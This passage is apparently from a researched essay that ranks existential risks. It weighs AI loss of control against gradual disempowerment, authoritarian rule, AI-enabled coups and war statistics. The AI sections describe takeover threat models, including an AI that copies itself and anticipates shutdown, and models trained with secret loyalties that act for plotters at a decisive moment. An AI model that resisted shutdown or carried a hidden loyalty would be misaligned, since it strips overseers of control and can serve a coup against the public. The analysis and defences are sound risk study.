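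The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found a low risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

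Both sides can cite the October verdict. It is good evidence that the models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. But the second premise is about AI that outperforms the best experts, and if the risk is low because capabilities are weak, the verdict will stop being reassuring as capabilities improve.

### Gradual disempowerment

AI could also displace people without rebelling and without anyone misusing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen through ordinary competition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

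1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people control them directly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles. A company or government that refuses to use it falls behind its competitors.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose bargaining power. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated industry has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content, much as some oil states depend little on taxpayers.
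4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that no longer need human workers can spend their wealth on lobbying and media, which changes the laws and opinions that might have restrained them.
5. Eventually people can no longer influence the institutions they depend on, even if they still hold elections and own property on paper.

No AI system needs to deceive anyone or disobey an instruction at any step. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the owners could all still regret the result.

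The obvious objection is that people would notice, and would still have votes and property for much of the process. They could use these to tax automated industry, reserve some decisions for people or spread the ownership of AI more widely. Advanced AI might also help ordinary citizens understand what was happening and bargain for a better deal. The reply is that votes and property rights depend on institutions to enforce them, and by step three those institutions have less reason to do so. A country that acted alone would also give up some wealth and military strength.

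That reply is strongest late in the process and rather weak early on. Governments have restrained profitable industries before, and a slow danger gives them more chances to try. The argument also requires AI to replace people almost completely. If people remain essential in even a few important roles, they keep some of their leverage. So gradual disempowerment is a serious possibility, but it is hard to see how anyone could assign it a probability, and its slowness makes it less urgent than a sudden takeover unless people lose their leverage before they recognise the danger. (Whether a small group could use AI to seize power deliberately is a question about authoritarian rule as much as about AI.)

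### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known alternative to this whole picture is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades and with people in charge. They accept that AI methods improve quickly, but argue that turning a method into a useful product takes longer, and that reorganising workplaces around it takes longer still. Factories took around forty years to get large productivity gains from electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Adoption is slower again where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when outsiders evaluated it.

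Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, because a very capable system still has only the money, access and authority that people give it. Companies already have ways to limit risky technology, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight restrictions on access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a company would not trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in minor ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. They prefer policies that build resilience, so that society can absorb many kinds of failure. They worry that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

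The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals, courts and most offices. It works less well for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it, without a regulator's permission or a redesigned factory. If METR's estimate is roughly right, adoption is fast at these companies, where it could speed up AI development itself. The argument about control has a similar gap, because a developer can restrict a system's access and still get the restrictions wrong, as OpenAI's July breach showed. But the breach did not become a catastrophe, which fits the view that society can absorb such failures, at least with the systems of mid-2026.

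Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in November 2025, when they and members of the AI Futures Project published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, and that AI as powerful as *AI 2027* describes would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the first premise, since the history of electricity would no longer offer much reassurance to someone who became convinced that such AI would exist by 2028.

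AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, argues that talk of extinction and superintelligence diverts attention from harms that automated systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions, and from the companies responsible for them. This objection is to the argument's effects, so all four premises could be true even if AlgorithmWatch is right. It still matters for priorities, because a legislature that spends its time on hypothetical AI takeovers has less time to deal with unfair welfare algorithms.

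Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether attention to existential risk from AI diverts concern from its immediate harms, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This counts against the view that the two simply compete for public concern. The experiments provide little evidence about how governments and donors divide their time and money, where competition is probably stronger.

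### Whether people could recover

Extinction is permanent, so the third premise is in doubt only for disasters that leave people alive. The main reason to expect those to be permanent is that a system able to seize control could probably keep it, by copying itself to many places and anticipating attempts to shut it down. Christiano told Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, and that "it would be hard for humanity to recover".

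People might also lose the option of stopping AI development before any system seized control. Christiano worries that China could steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. American companies would then find it very hard to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong, because a rival would have the same technology. On this account, poor computer security is part of the existential risk, and Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

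The best objection is that many AI disasters would not be permanent. A cyberattack that shut down banks and power stations could kill many people, but engineers would eventually repair the damage. Even a pandemic designed with AI's help would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild civilisation if it collapsed. Anthropic's assessment treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It is therefore a mistake to estimate the probability of any AI catastrophe and then assume it would be as permanent as the worst one.

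Another objection is that permanent loss of control might not be so bad. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. If AI systems took over and looked after humanity generously, people would permanently lose control but might still have good prospects. However, people have only seen AI behave well while they could still correct it. That is some evidence of how it would behave without supervision, but not very strong evidence to rely on when nobody would get a second attempt.

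The third premise seems right about a takeover by a superintelligence, and perhaps about the end state of gradual disempowerment, but it is doubtful for most kinds of misuse. The argument for AI's special status therefore rests mainly on loss of control, the route to catastrophe with the least direct evidence.

### Comparing AI with its rivals

The most widely cited comparison comes from Ord's book *The Precipice*. For each danger, Ord gave a best guess of the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In February 2024 Ord reviewed the four largest topics, without publishing new numbers:

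| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate | Ord's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed, with no clear direction |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed, with no clear direction |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Higher |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Lower |

None of these figures comes from a formal model. For AI, Ord started from about an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, which was roughly what AI researchers then believed. Ord then judged how likely such systems would be to take control of humanity's future, given how difficult alignment looked. A total of one in ten implies a chance of about one in five at this second step. The estimate allows for people responding to the danger.

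Ord's figure of one in 1,000 for nuclear war is the chance that such a war will happen and either cause extinction or permanently end civilisation. He thought nuclear war itself was more likely than that. His estimate is low because scientists knew of no way in which a war with the arsenals of the time would cause extinction, and there was no solid account of how it would end civilisation permanently. By 2024 Ord thought the danger had grown, because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. Larger arsenals would also weaken the original reason for a low estimate.

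Ord thought competition between the world's largest companies had made AI more dangerous, but governments had started to take the danger seriously. He found language models partly reassuring because, unlike the game-playing systems that led the field in 2020, they were not inherently agents pursuing goals, and they had absorbed a huge amount of information about human values. He thought the remaining problem was "about making them care". Language models are now somewhat less reassuring because companies sell them as agents.

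The two-step calculation also shows how newer forecasts would change Ord's number. Even Erdil's median of 2040 leaves eight decades of Ord's hundred-year period, so the chance of reaching such AI now looks much higher than one in two. If it were close to certain and the second step stayed at one in five, the total would approach one in five. But there's no particular reason to hold the second step constant, since researchers have learned a good deal about AI systems since 2020, some of it encouraging and some of it worrying.

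Critics object to putting a probability on extinction from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible foundations for a probability: past frequencies, a tested theory and personal judgement. There are no past frequencies because no AI system has ever caused an extinction, and nobody has a tested theory of how one would. That leaves judgement, which looks like a measurement when it is stated as a number. Even good forecasters can't prove their skill on such questions, because they can't build up a record on events that happen at most once. Thorstad also worries that estimates of existential risk tend to stay highest for the dangers that are hardest to examine.

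That worry applies to Ord's comparison. His estimate for nuclear war is low partly because people have studied it for decades and found no clear route to extinction, while his estimate for AI is high partly because nobody can rule one out. More research might eventually lower the AI estimate, as it did for climate change, but it might also show that the danger is worse.

In *The Precipice*, Ord defends using numbers because phrases such as "serious risk" are even more misleading, since one reader will take them to mean 1% and another 50%. That is a good reason to publish a guess, provided nobody reads too much into it. Ord usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. The estimate for AI is 100 times the estimate for nuclear war, so AI would still be the larger risk if the first were five times too high and the second five times too low. But the AI estimate is only three times the one for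 engineered pandemics, and that gap is too small to show which risk is larger. Some of the pandemic risk may also belong to AI, because Ord's AI estimate covers unaligned systems but not people who use AI to design a pathogen.

Ord gives no separate estimate for authoritarian rule or polarisation. His numbers therefore support the fourth premise when AI is compared with nuclear war, but only weakly when it is compared with engineered pandemics. They give the premise almost no support when AI is compared with a permanent world dictatorship, which would last as long as an AI takeover and might be about as likely.

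### The sense in which AI would be dominant

If all four premises hold, and each "could" has a substantial probability, AI is the dominant risk in the sense that it has the greatest expected harm over the coming century. This can be true without giving great weight to future generations. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, and war has a 20% chance of killing one billion. AI's expected toll is then 800 million deaths, compared with 200 million for war. The two would be equal if AI's probability were 2.5%. Below that, AI ranks first only for those who also count the future lives that extinction would prevent.

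The argument also supports the claim that AI is the most urgent risk, but only if the shorter forecasts are right. If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, safety work that begins in 2030 may be useless. Under Erdil's median forecast there is probably more time, but a 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years is still a reason not to wait.

The premises don't establish that AI accounts for the largest share of total catastrophic risk, that it raises other risks the most, or that reducing AI risk is the best use of the next million dollars.

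## Authoritarian rule as a rival to AI risk

People who rank authoritarian rule above AI usually argue that authoritarian rule already harms billions of people, is spreading, and removes the means of correcting every other mistake. The first claim is hard to dispute, and AI has done no comparable harm. EA Forum's *Safeguarding liberal democracy* cites an estimate that totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life, killed over 125 million people in the twentieth century, mostly in the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and communist China.

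The third and most ambitious claim is that authoritarian rule prevents a society from correcting its mistakes. During the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and no newspaper or opposition party could expose the error. Tens of millions of people died. A government that silences its critics could mishandle a pandemic or a dangerous AI system in the same way. But democracies also persist in mistakes, and China's leaders did eventually abandon the policies behind the famine. Unless a regime is permanent, authoritarian rule makes mistakes harder to correct than they are in a democracy, but not impossible.

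### How fast authoritarian rule is spreading

Three organisations publish the best-known yearly measures of democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, surveys thousands of country experts. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each indicator, and it publishes an uncertainty range with every score. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, the rule of law and the limits that courts and parliaments place on leaders.

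Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores each country from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, for a total out of 100. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) gives each country an overall score out of 10, which is the average of its scores for elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. EIU has traditionally based these five scores on 60 questions, which its analysts answer partly from opinion surveys.

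| | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 179 countries | 195 countries and 13 territories | 167 countries and territories |
| Direction of change | 44 countries becoming more autocratic, 18 more democratic | 54 countries fell in 2025, 35 rose | Nearly 75% of countries rose or stayed the same in 2025 |
| Fall in the US score, 2024 to 2025 | 0.18 out of 1 | 3 out of 100 | 0.2 out of 10 |

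The last row shows how much the size of the decline depends on the method. All three organisations think American democracy deteriorated in 2025, but the fall is 18% of the scale for V-Dem, 3% for Freedom House and 2% for EIU. V-Dem's index gives a lot of weight to limits on the executive, where its experts saw most of the damage. They saw little or no change in the conduct of elections, partly because they rate elections only in years when one is held.

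Estimates of how many people live under authoritarian rule differ even more. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts 74% of the world's population in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump's Inauguration* quotes EIU's figure of 39.2% for authoritarian regimes. Much of the gap comes from India, which has nearly 18% of the world's people. V-Dem classes it as an "electoral autocracy", a regime whose elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic, while EIU classes it as a flawed democracy. EIU also has a "hybrid" category between democracy and authoritarianism, which V-Dem lacks.

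India also accounts for most of a drop reported in Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). The share of people living in countries rated Free fell from 46% to 21% in two decades, and roughly 18 of those 25 points come from Freedom House's decision to move India from Free to Partly Free. That doesn't make the decision wrong, but it means the drop came mostly from one country rather than from dozens of separate collapses.

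Nord and colleagues find that democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level for the average person but only to its 1995 level in the average country. They prefer the per-person measure because they do not think that progress in a small country makes up for decline in a large one. That is reasonable for measuring how many people are affected, but the country average is a better guide to whether democracies in general are failing. V-Dem's own steering committee took a calmer view when it released the same data, noting that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

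EIU is the most optimistic of the three. Its world average rose from 5.17 to 5.19 in 2025, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*. EIU thinks the long decline has ended in many regions, although scores are still falling in the United States and in Asia as a whole. A rise of 0.02 points is too small to prove much. Since EIU's index began, thirteen countries have dropped from hybrid to authoritarian, and only seven have moved the other way.

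### Whether the decline is real

Most of these scores depend on expert judgement, so they could fall if talk of the death of democracy made experts gloomier, even if nothing had changed in the countries they were rating. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), therefore looked at things that observers can count, such as how often governments lose elections and how many journalists are killed. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy.

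Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributes the difference to the range of indicators. A count of murdered journalists misses those who stay silent out of fear, so an autocrat who succeeds in frightening the press might look better on the objective measure. In a later exchange, Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, accepted that their data might miss a decline in civil liberties. They then asked why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, they are not staying in power longer. One possible answer is that leaders really are trying to, but are failing because voters punish them for it.

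*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts' gloom about democracy worldwide lowers their ratings of individual countries. It surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Half were asked about the global trend before rating the trend in the country they knew best, and half afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those asked about the global trend first rated their own countries at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Oddly, thinking about global democracy first did lower experts' ratings of the restaurants in their country, from 0.71 to 0.63.

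The experiment is evidence against a large bias, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The results are compatible with an effect of up to about a tenth of the scale, and a single question is a much weaker influence than ten years of alarming headlines. About 20% of the experts chose to take part, and V-Dem published the study itself. Marquardt and colleagues also compared experts' opinions with the scores those experts had actually submitted. The scores followed the experts' views of their own countries more closely than their views of the world, as one would hope.

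Replacing the experts with AI does not settle the matter either. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) reports that two language models largely agreed with V-Dem's experts about many countries, but when they disagreed, one was consistently too pessimistic and the other consistently too generous.

The decline in democracy is probably real, but it is modest in the average country and severe in a few very large ones. According to Re: Russia's summary, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, observes that the present wave has so far moved much more slowly than those of the twentieth century and has typically involved less violence. It is fair to say that authoritarian rule has been spreading since about 2005, but that is no reason to expect the whole world to become authoritarian.

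### Whether a dictatorship could last for ever

A world full of ordinary dictatorships would be a disaster, but not an existential one, because such regimes end. Of the countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2005, 71% had the same rating twenty years later. If each had a 71% chance of remaining Not Free through every twenty-year period, about 18% would do so for a century and 3% for two centuries. The real figures would be somewhat higher, since some regimes are much sturdier than others. Authoritarian rule could become permanent only if something stopped the usual causes of collapse from working.

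The best-known account of how that might happen is "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The great totalitarian regimes did not usually fall to popular uprisings. Nazi Germany lost a war after twelve years. The Soviet Union and China became much milder after Stalin and Mao died, because the next leaders did not share their zeal.
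2. A regime that wants to last must therefore find successors as committed as its founder.
3. While freer countries exist, the regime has to learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. The officials who do the learning see that life is better elsewhere and lose their faith, and the next leader comes from among these officials.
4. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and no better example for its officials to envy. It could isolate itself from new ideas without paying for it.

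In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that the main technological danger was anything that helped to solve the problem of succession, and the main political danger was movement towards world government. On his view, people who want a stronger world authority to control AI or nuclear weapons might be helping to bring about a worse catastrophe.

North Korea is the hardest case for the third step. The same family has ruled it since 1948, even though neighbouring South Korea is far richer and freer. A contributor to a discussion in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* suggested that a dictator normally destroys anyone ruthless enough to be a threat, leaving only milder people to take over, but that a dictator who trusts a son can train him to be equally brutal. Another participant doubted that heredity was so reliable. North Korea's isolation has brought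 extreme poverty, which supports Caplan's view that isolation is harmful, but the regime's survival weakens the view that the harm is always fatal.

Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, or one twentieth of the 10% that Ord gave for unaligned AI. A regime that fell after a thousand years might not count as an existential catastrophe, although it would come close. Caplan admitted that the number involved guesswork. The conditional estimates in his chapter are more useful because they show what the danger depends on. His probability dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if only one country remained.

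80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is also fairly sceptical. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Very few regimes have managed even one of these for long. But both assessments rely on a history in which every dictator needed other people's cooperation and eventually died.

### The exits that AI might close

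Dictatorships have ended through succession, revolt, defeat in war and the pressure of rival states. AI would affect these unequally.

AI could make the greatest difference to succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals almost indefinitely, because software can make exact copies of itself and check them for errors. A dictator could leave the state to a system that would never change its goals, take bribes or die. This would achieve Caplan's second step without a human heir. However, it requires an AI that reliably does what its owner intends, and no developer has solved this problem, known as alignment. A dictator who handed power to a badly aligned system would cause a loss of control to AI instead of preserving the dictatorship.

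Revolt becomes harder if the police can identify everyone who takes part, and there is good evidence that this already happens on a small scale. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of protests in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. They found that unrest in an area led its government to buy more of these systems. People protest more in good weather, so the economists used the weather to test whether the systems reduced protest. In places that had bought more of them, good weather produced fewer protests than it otherwise would have.

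The firms that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, for both commercial customers and the government. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which made repression more effective. In at least one technology, then, political control helped a regime keep up with its rivals, whereas Caplan's dilemma assumed that a closed regime would fall behind.

The study is limited evidence about lock-in because it covers local protests in one country, whose government was secure before it bought any cameras. Suppressing a demonstration is also much easier than preventing a split among generals or party leaders, who can switch a surveillance system off. The findings support the claim that AI makes autocrats somewhat safer from their citizens, but not that it makes them safe from rivals within the regime.

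Some authoritarian regimes are already unlikely to end through defeat in war, because they have nuclear weapons and nobody has ever conquered a country that had them. AI could make such a defeat more likely by giving one side an overwhelming military advantage, which could be good or bad depending on which side gained it.

That leaves rival states, which AI does not remove by itself. If several countries have similar systems, each can still offer refuge to the others' dissidents and an example of a different way to live. The danger is that one country or company gets so far ahead that the rest can no longer compete. The fast software-only singularity that Kokotajlo and Erdil debate would make such a lead more likely, since a rival who started six months late might be years behind. The probability of a permanent dictatorship therefore depends partly on how quickly AI improves and how capable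 it eventually becomes.

### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could help someone establish a lasting dictatorship. It starts from the premise that anyone seizing power has always needed many helpers. Soldiers have to fire on crowds and officials have to carry out illegal orders, and coups often fail because too many of them refuse. An AI workforce that replaced these people could remove that protection against coups.

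They identify three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace human staff with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law or the constitution. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally while an army or a ministry came to depend on it and then, at the decisive moment, acted for whoever it was loyal to. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and find weaknesses in everyone else's defences.

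How someone could use AI to seize power depends on their position. A head of state could dismantle democracy step by step, as elected autocrats do now, but with constant help from AI in surveillance, propaganda and legal manoeuvring. A small group within or outside the armed forces could take over military systems that no longer need human crews. The head of an AI company could start without an army or political office and use an enormous technological lead to build enough economic and military strength to overpower a state. This last route sounds the most far-fetched, and it requires very rapid progress and a government that fails to react. A military coup using AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters requires less, because the armed forces would install the systems themselves.

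Davidson and colleagues also propose defences. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. Governments could require military AI to follow the law, and buy it from more than one supplier. Detecting a well-hidden loyalty might need a scientific breakthrough, but the other measures don't.

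Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence is an argument about incentives and abilities. Its weakest assumption is probably that the plotters' AI will be far ahead of everyone else's. If courts, journalists and opposition parties have systems nearly as good, AI might be as useful for exposing a conspiracy as for carrying one out. As with gradual disempowerment, the argument also makes the strong assumption that AI can replace the people a regime depends on. If the regime still needs even a few million soldiers, engineers and officials, they can refuse to cooperate.

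### Who owns the danger

Some people conclude, reasonably, that lasting authoritarianism should be counted as an AI risk. Ordinary dictatorships end, and advanced AI is the most plausible new reason why one might not. A coup by the head of an AI company would not require an existing authoritarian government. On this view, today's autocracies are a serious present evil but add little to existential risk without AI.

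Caplan's estimates are evidence against treating AI as the whole explanation. They range from 0.1% to 25% depending on a political condition, the number of independent countries, and they don't assume anything like current AI. Other technologies could also help a regime. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Caplan's candidates include better surveillance, control over people's behaviour and longer lives for leaders. AI may speed up all three, but a regime might achieve them without it.

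The opposite conclusion, that AI is only a tool like radio or the machine gun and the danger lies in the people who use it, is right about intentions but less convincing about causes. A model with a secret loyalty has one because somebody put it there. Radio helped dictators address their subjects, but it didn't replace the police. A technology that lets a ruler govern without willing helpers adds to the danger itself, because it removes a limit that has applied to every ruler in history.

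People who see the danger as purely political will concentrate on elections, courts and a free press, which would do little to stop a military AI system secretly built to serve a particular person or group. A purely technical view leads to work on making AI obey its owner, which is also what a would-be dictator wants. Progress on alignment could therefore lower the risk of losing control of AI while raising the risk of a permanent dictatorship, unless the systems also refuse illegal orders from the people in charge of them.

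So this danger usually requires both conditions, like the joint risk from rapid AI and great-power hostility in the earlier example. It can go under either heading, but the choice affects authoritarianism's rank more than AI's. Without this joint risk, authoritarian rule has little claim to be an existential risk, though it still causes huge suffering. AI would keep its claim, because people could lose control of it even if there were no dictator. Authoritarianism could rank first only if the joint risk is larger than the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no solid estimate of the joint risk.

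### The debate among effective altruists

In 2026, the question of which risk to put first became pressing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them are longtermists, who give great weight to future generations and have traditionally prioritised AI and engineered pandemics. Tremlett (2026), in *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*, asked users of effective altruism's main forum to choose a topic for its next debate week. The most popular proposal, with 59 points, was that countering democratic backsliding is now more urgent than the traditional longtermist concerns. The runner-up, a question about how best to make AI safe, received 36. Users were voting on what to discuss, so the result does not show how many agreed with the claim.

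The usual objection is that many people already do this work. In *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn't EAs Help Animals?*, Alene describes large protests within a few blocks of home, and friends and relatives who talk of little else, while hardly anyone works on the suffering of farmed animals. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, which has far fewer workers and donors than democracy does. If the thousandth person on a problem achieves less than the tenth, effective altruists should work on problems that have fewer people.

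Others in that discussion replied that democracy is a precondition for everything else, because repressive governments would not let anyone campaign against poverty, factory farming or existential risk. Tobias Häberli answered that food, water and the internet are preconditions too, and that nobody thinks this makes them priorities for the movement. Häberli accepted that losing democracy would be terrible, but thought it was still fairly unlikely and doubted that many easy improvements remained after centuries of effort. This is a good answer to the general form of the argument, because a precondition is a priority only if it is in danger and extra work would make a difference.

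A better reply to the neglectedness objection is that a crowded field can have neglected parts. Another participant pointed out that donors already give large sums to support democracy, so advice on where to send the money could do a lot of good without drawing funds from other causes. Giving Green, which advises donors on climate charities, has directed 56 million dollars through its advice, even though climate change was already a well-known cause.

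Work on AI and political power is a clearer example. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) lists the risk of AI-enabled coups and the preservation of democracy as separate causes alongside AI safety. MacAskill thinks the movement would do more good by spreading its people and money across more causes, and says that many of the newer ones have almost no trained people. Of the millions of people who may march for democracy, very few know how to inspect a military AI system for a hidden loyalty.

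The argument from urgency depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it comes in 2027 or 2028, the governments in office over the next few years will decide who controls it, and a country that loses its checks on executive power now may not have time to restore them. Häberli noted that the United States is a special case because companies will probably build most of the technology there. Under Erdil's median forecast of 2040, several elections would come first, and countries would be more likely to reverse ordinary backsliding in time. People who expect advanced AI soon therefore have the strongest reason to worry about American democracy, even if they consider AI the greater danger.

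That reasoning supports a fairly narrow kind of democracy work, namely protecting the courts, legislatures and independent agencies that could stop a leader from taking personal control of advanced AI. It gives much less support to general efforts to raise democracy scores around the world, which receive most of the existing funding.

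## Armed conflict and nuclear war as a rival to AI risk

The case for ranking war first rests on existing dangers rather than forecasts about technology. Wars already kill hundreds of thousands of people a year, and nine countries have nuclear weapons, some of which could be launched within minutes of an order. By contrast, AI that outperforms the best experts in most fields does not exist yet.

In 2025 there were 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). It reports the latest figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, probably the most widely used source on organised violence. Thirteen of the conflicts were wars, defined as causing at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Conflicts between two states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record. Organised violence of all kinds killed about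 244,600 people in 2025, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine and 76,500 in one-sided violence against civilians, which rose sharply in Sudan. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, uses the same data and ranks 2025 as the third deadliest year since 1989.

At that rate, organised violence would kill a million people in about four years but take more than 3,000 years to kill 800 million. Today's wars are therefore a strong reason to rank conflict first under the one-million threshold, but they provide little evidence about the 10% threshold unless one of them becomes far larger.

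The weapons for a far larger war exist. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including 9,745 in military stockpiles. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. The total is less than a fifth of its 1980s peak, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. China, with around 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal fastest. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

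### A few wars cause most of the deaths

Half of the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 killed no more than about 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, as Clauset, Walter and colleagues point out in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). That single war adds about 175,000 deaths to the average of all 95 wars in the data, which is 22 times what the middle war killed. It also killed more than four times as many people in battle as all 38 wars between states from 1946 onwards in the same database. (Battle deaths leave out most civilians. Counting everyone, the Second World War killed about 73 million.)

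Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset found that wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −1.53. Wars at least ten times as large are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold range of war sizes accounts for roughly three times as many expected deaths as the range below it, so the expected total depends mostly on wars so large that history contains one example or none. Clauset compares this to a country where people's heights follow a power law but the average is still 1.7 metres. Most people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. An estimate of the average height based on a few hundred people would be badly wrong.

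The error usually makes war look safer than it is, because a short record probably leaves out the worst cases. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and corrected for this, capping the deaths in any war at the world's population. They estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the recorded average. The deadliest conflict relative to population was China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed perhaps 19% of humanity. It would still not meet the five-year version of the 10% threshold, because the killing took about sixty years. The 19% figure is also doubtful, because historians have sometimes inferred deaths in ancient China from tax records, which also shrink when tax collection breaks down.

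Most large wars start smaller and escalate. Clauset and colleagues tracked yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and found that fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but they found no such tendency in wars between states. If this difference is real, the rise from two interstate conflicts to eight is more worrying than the overall count of 65. The evidence is thin, though, because only 18 interstate conflicts in the data lasted longer than a year.

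### Whether war is in decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in war in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that great powers and rich countries fought one another constantly for centuries and then almost stopped after 1945. Nassim Taleb called this "long peace" a statistical illusion. Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that the drop was too sudden and too complete to be luck, and that countries had also shortened military service, spent a smaller share of their income on armies and almost given up conquering territory.

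Clauset tested whether the relative peace after 1940 could be luck. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of wars by deaths. Such a war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He simulated histories in which the danger never changed by giving each of the 95 wars a size drawn at random from the real ones. About 62% of these histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. If the danger has not changed, there is a 43% chance of another war as large as the Second World War in any given century.

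The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, if countries keep fighting about 50 wars a century, each century has a 13% chance of a war that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle.

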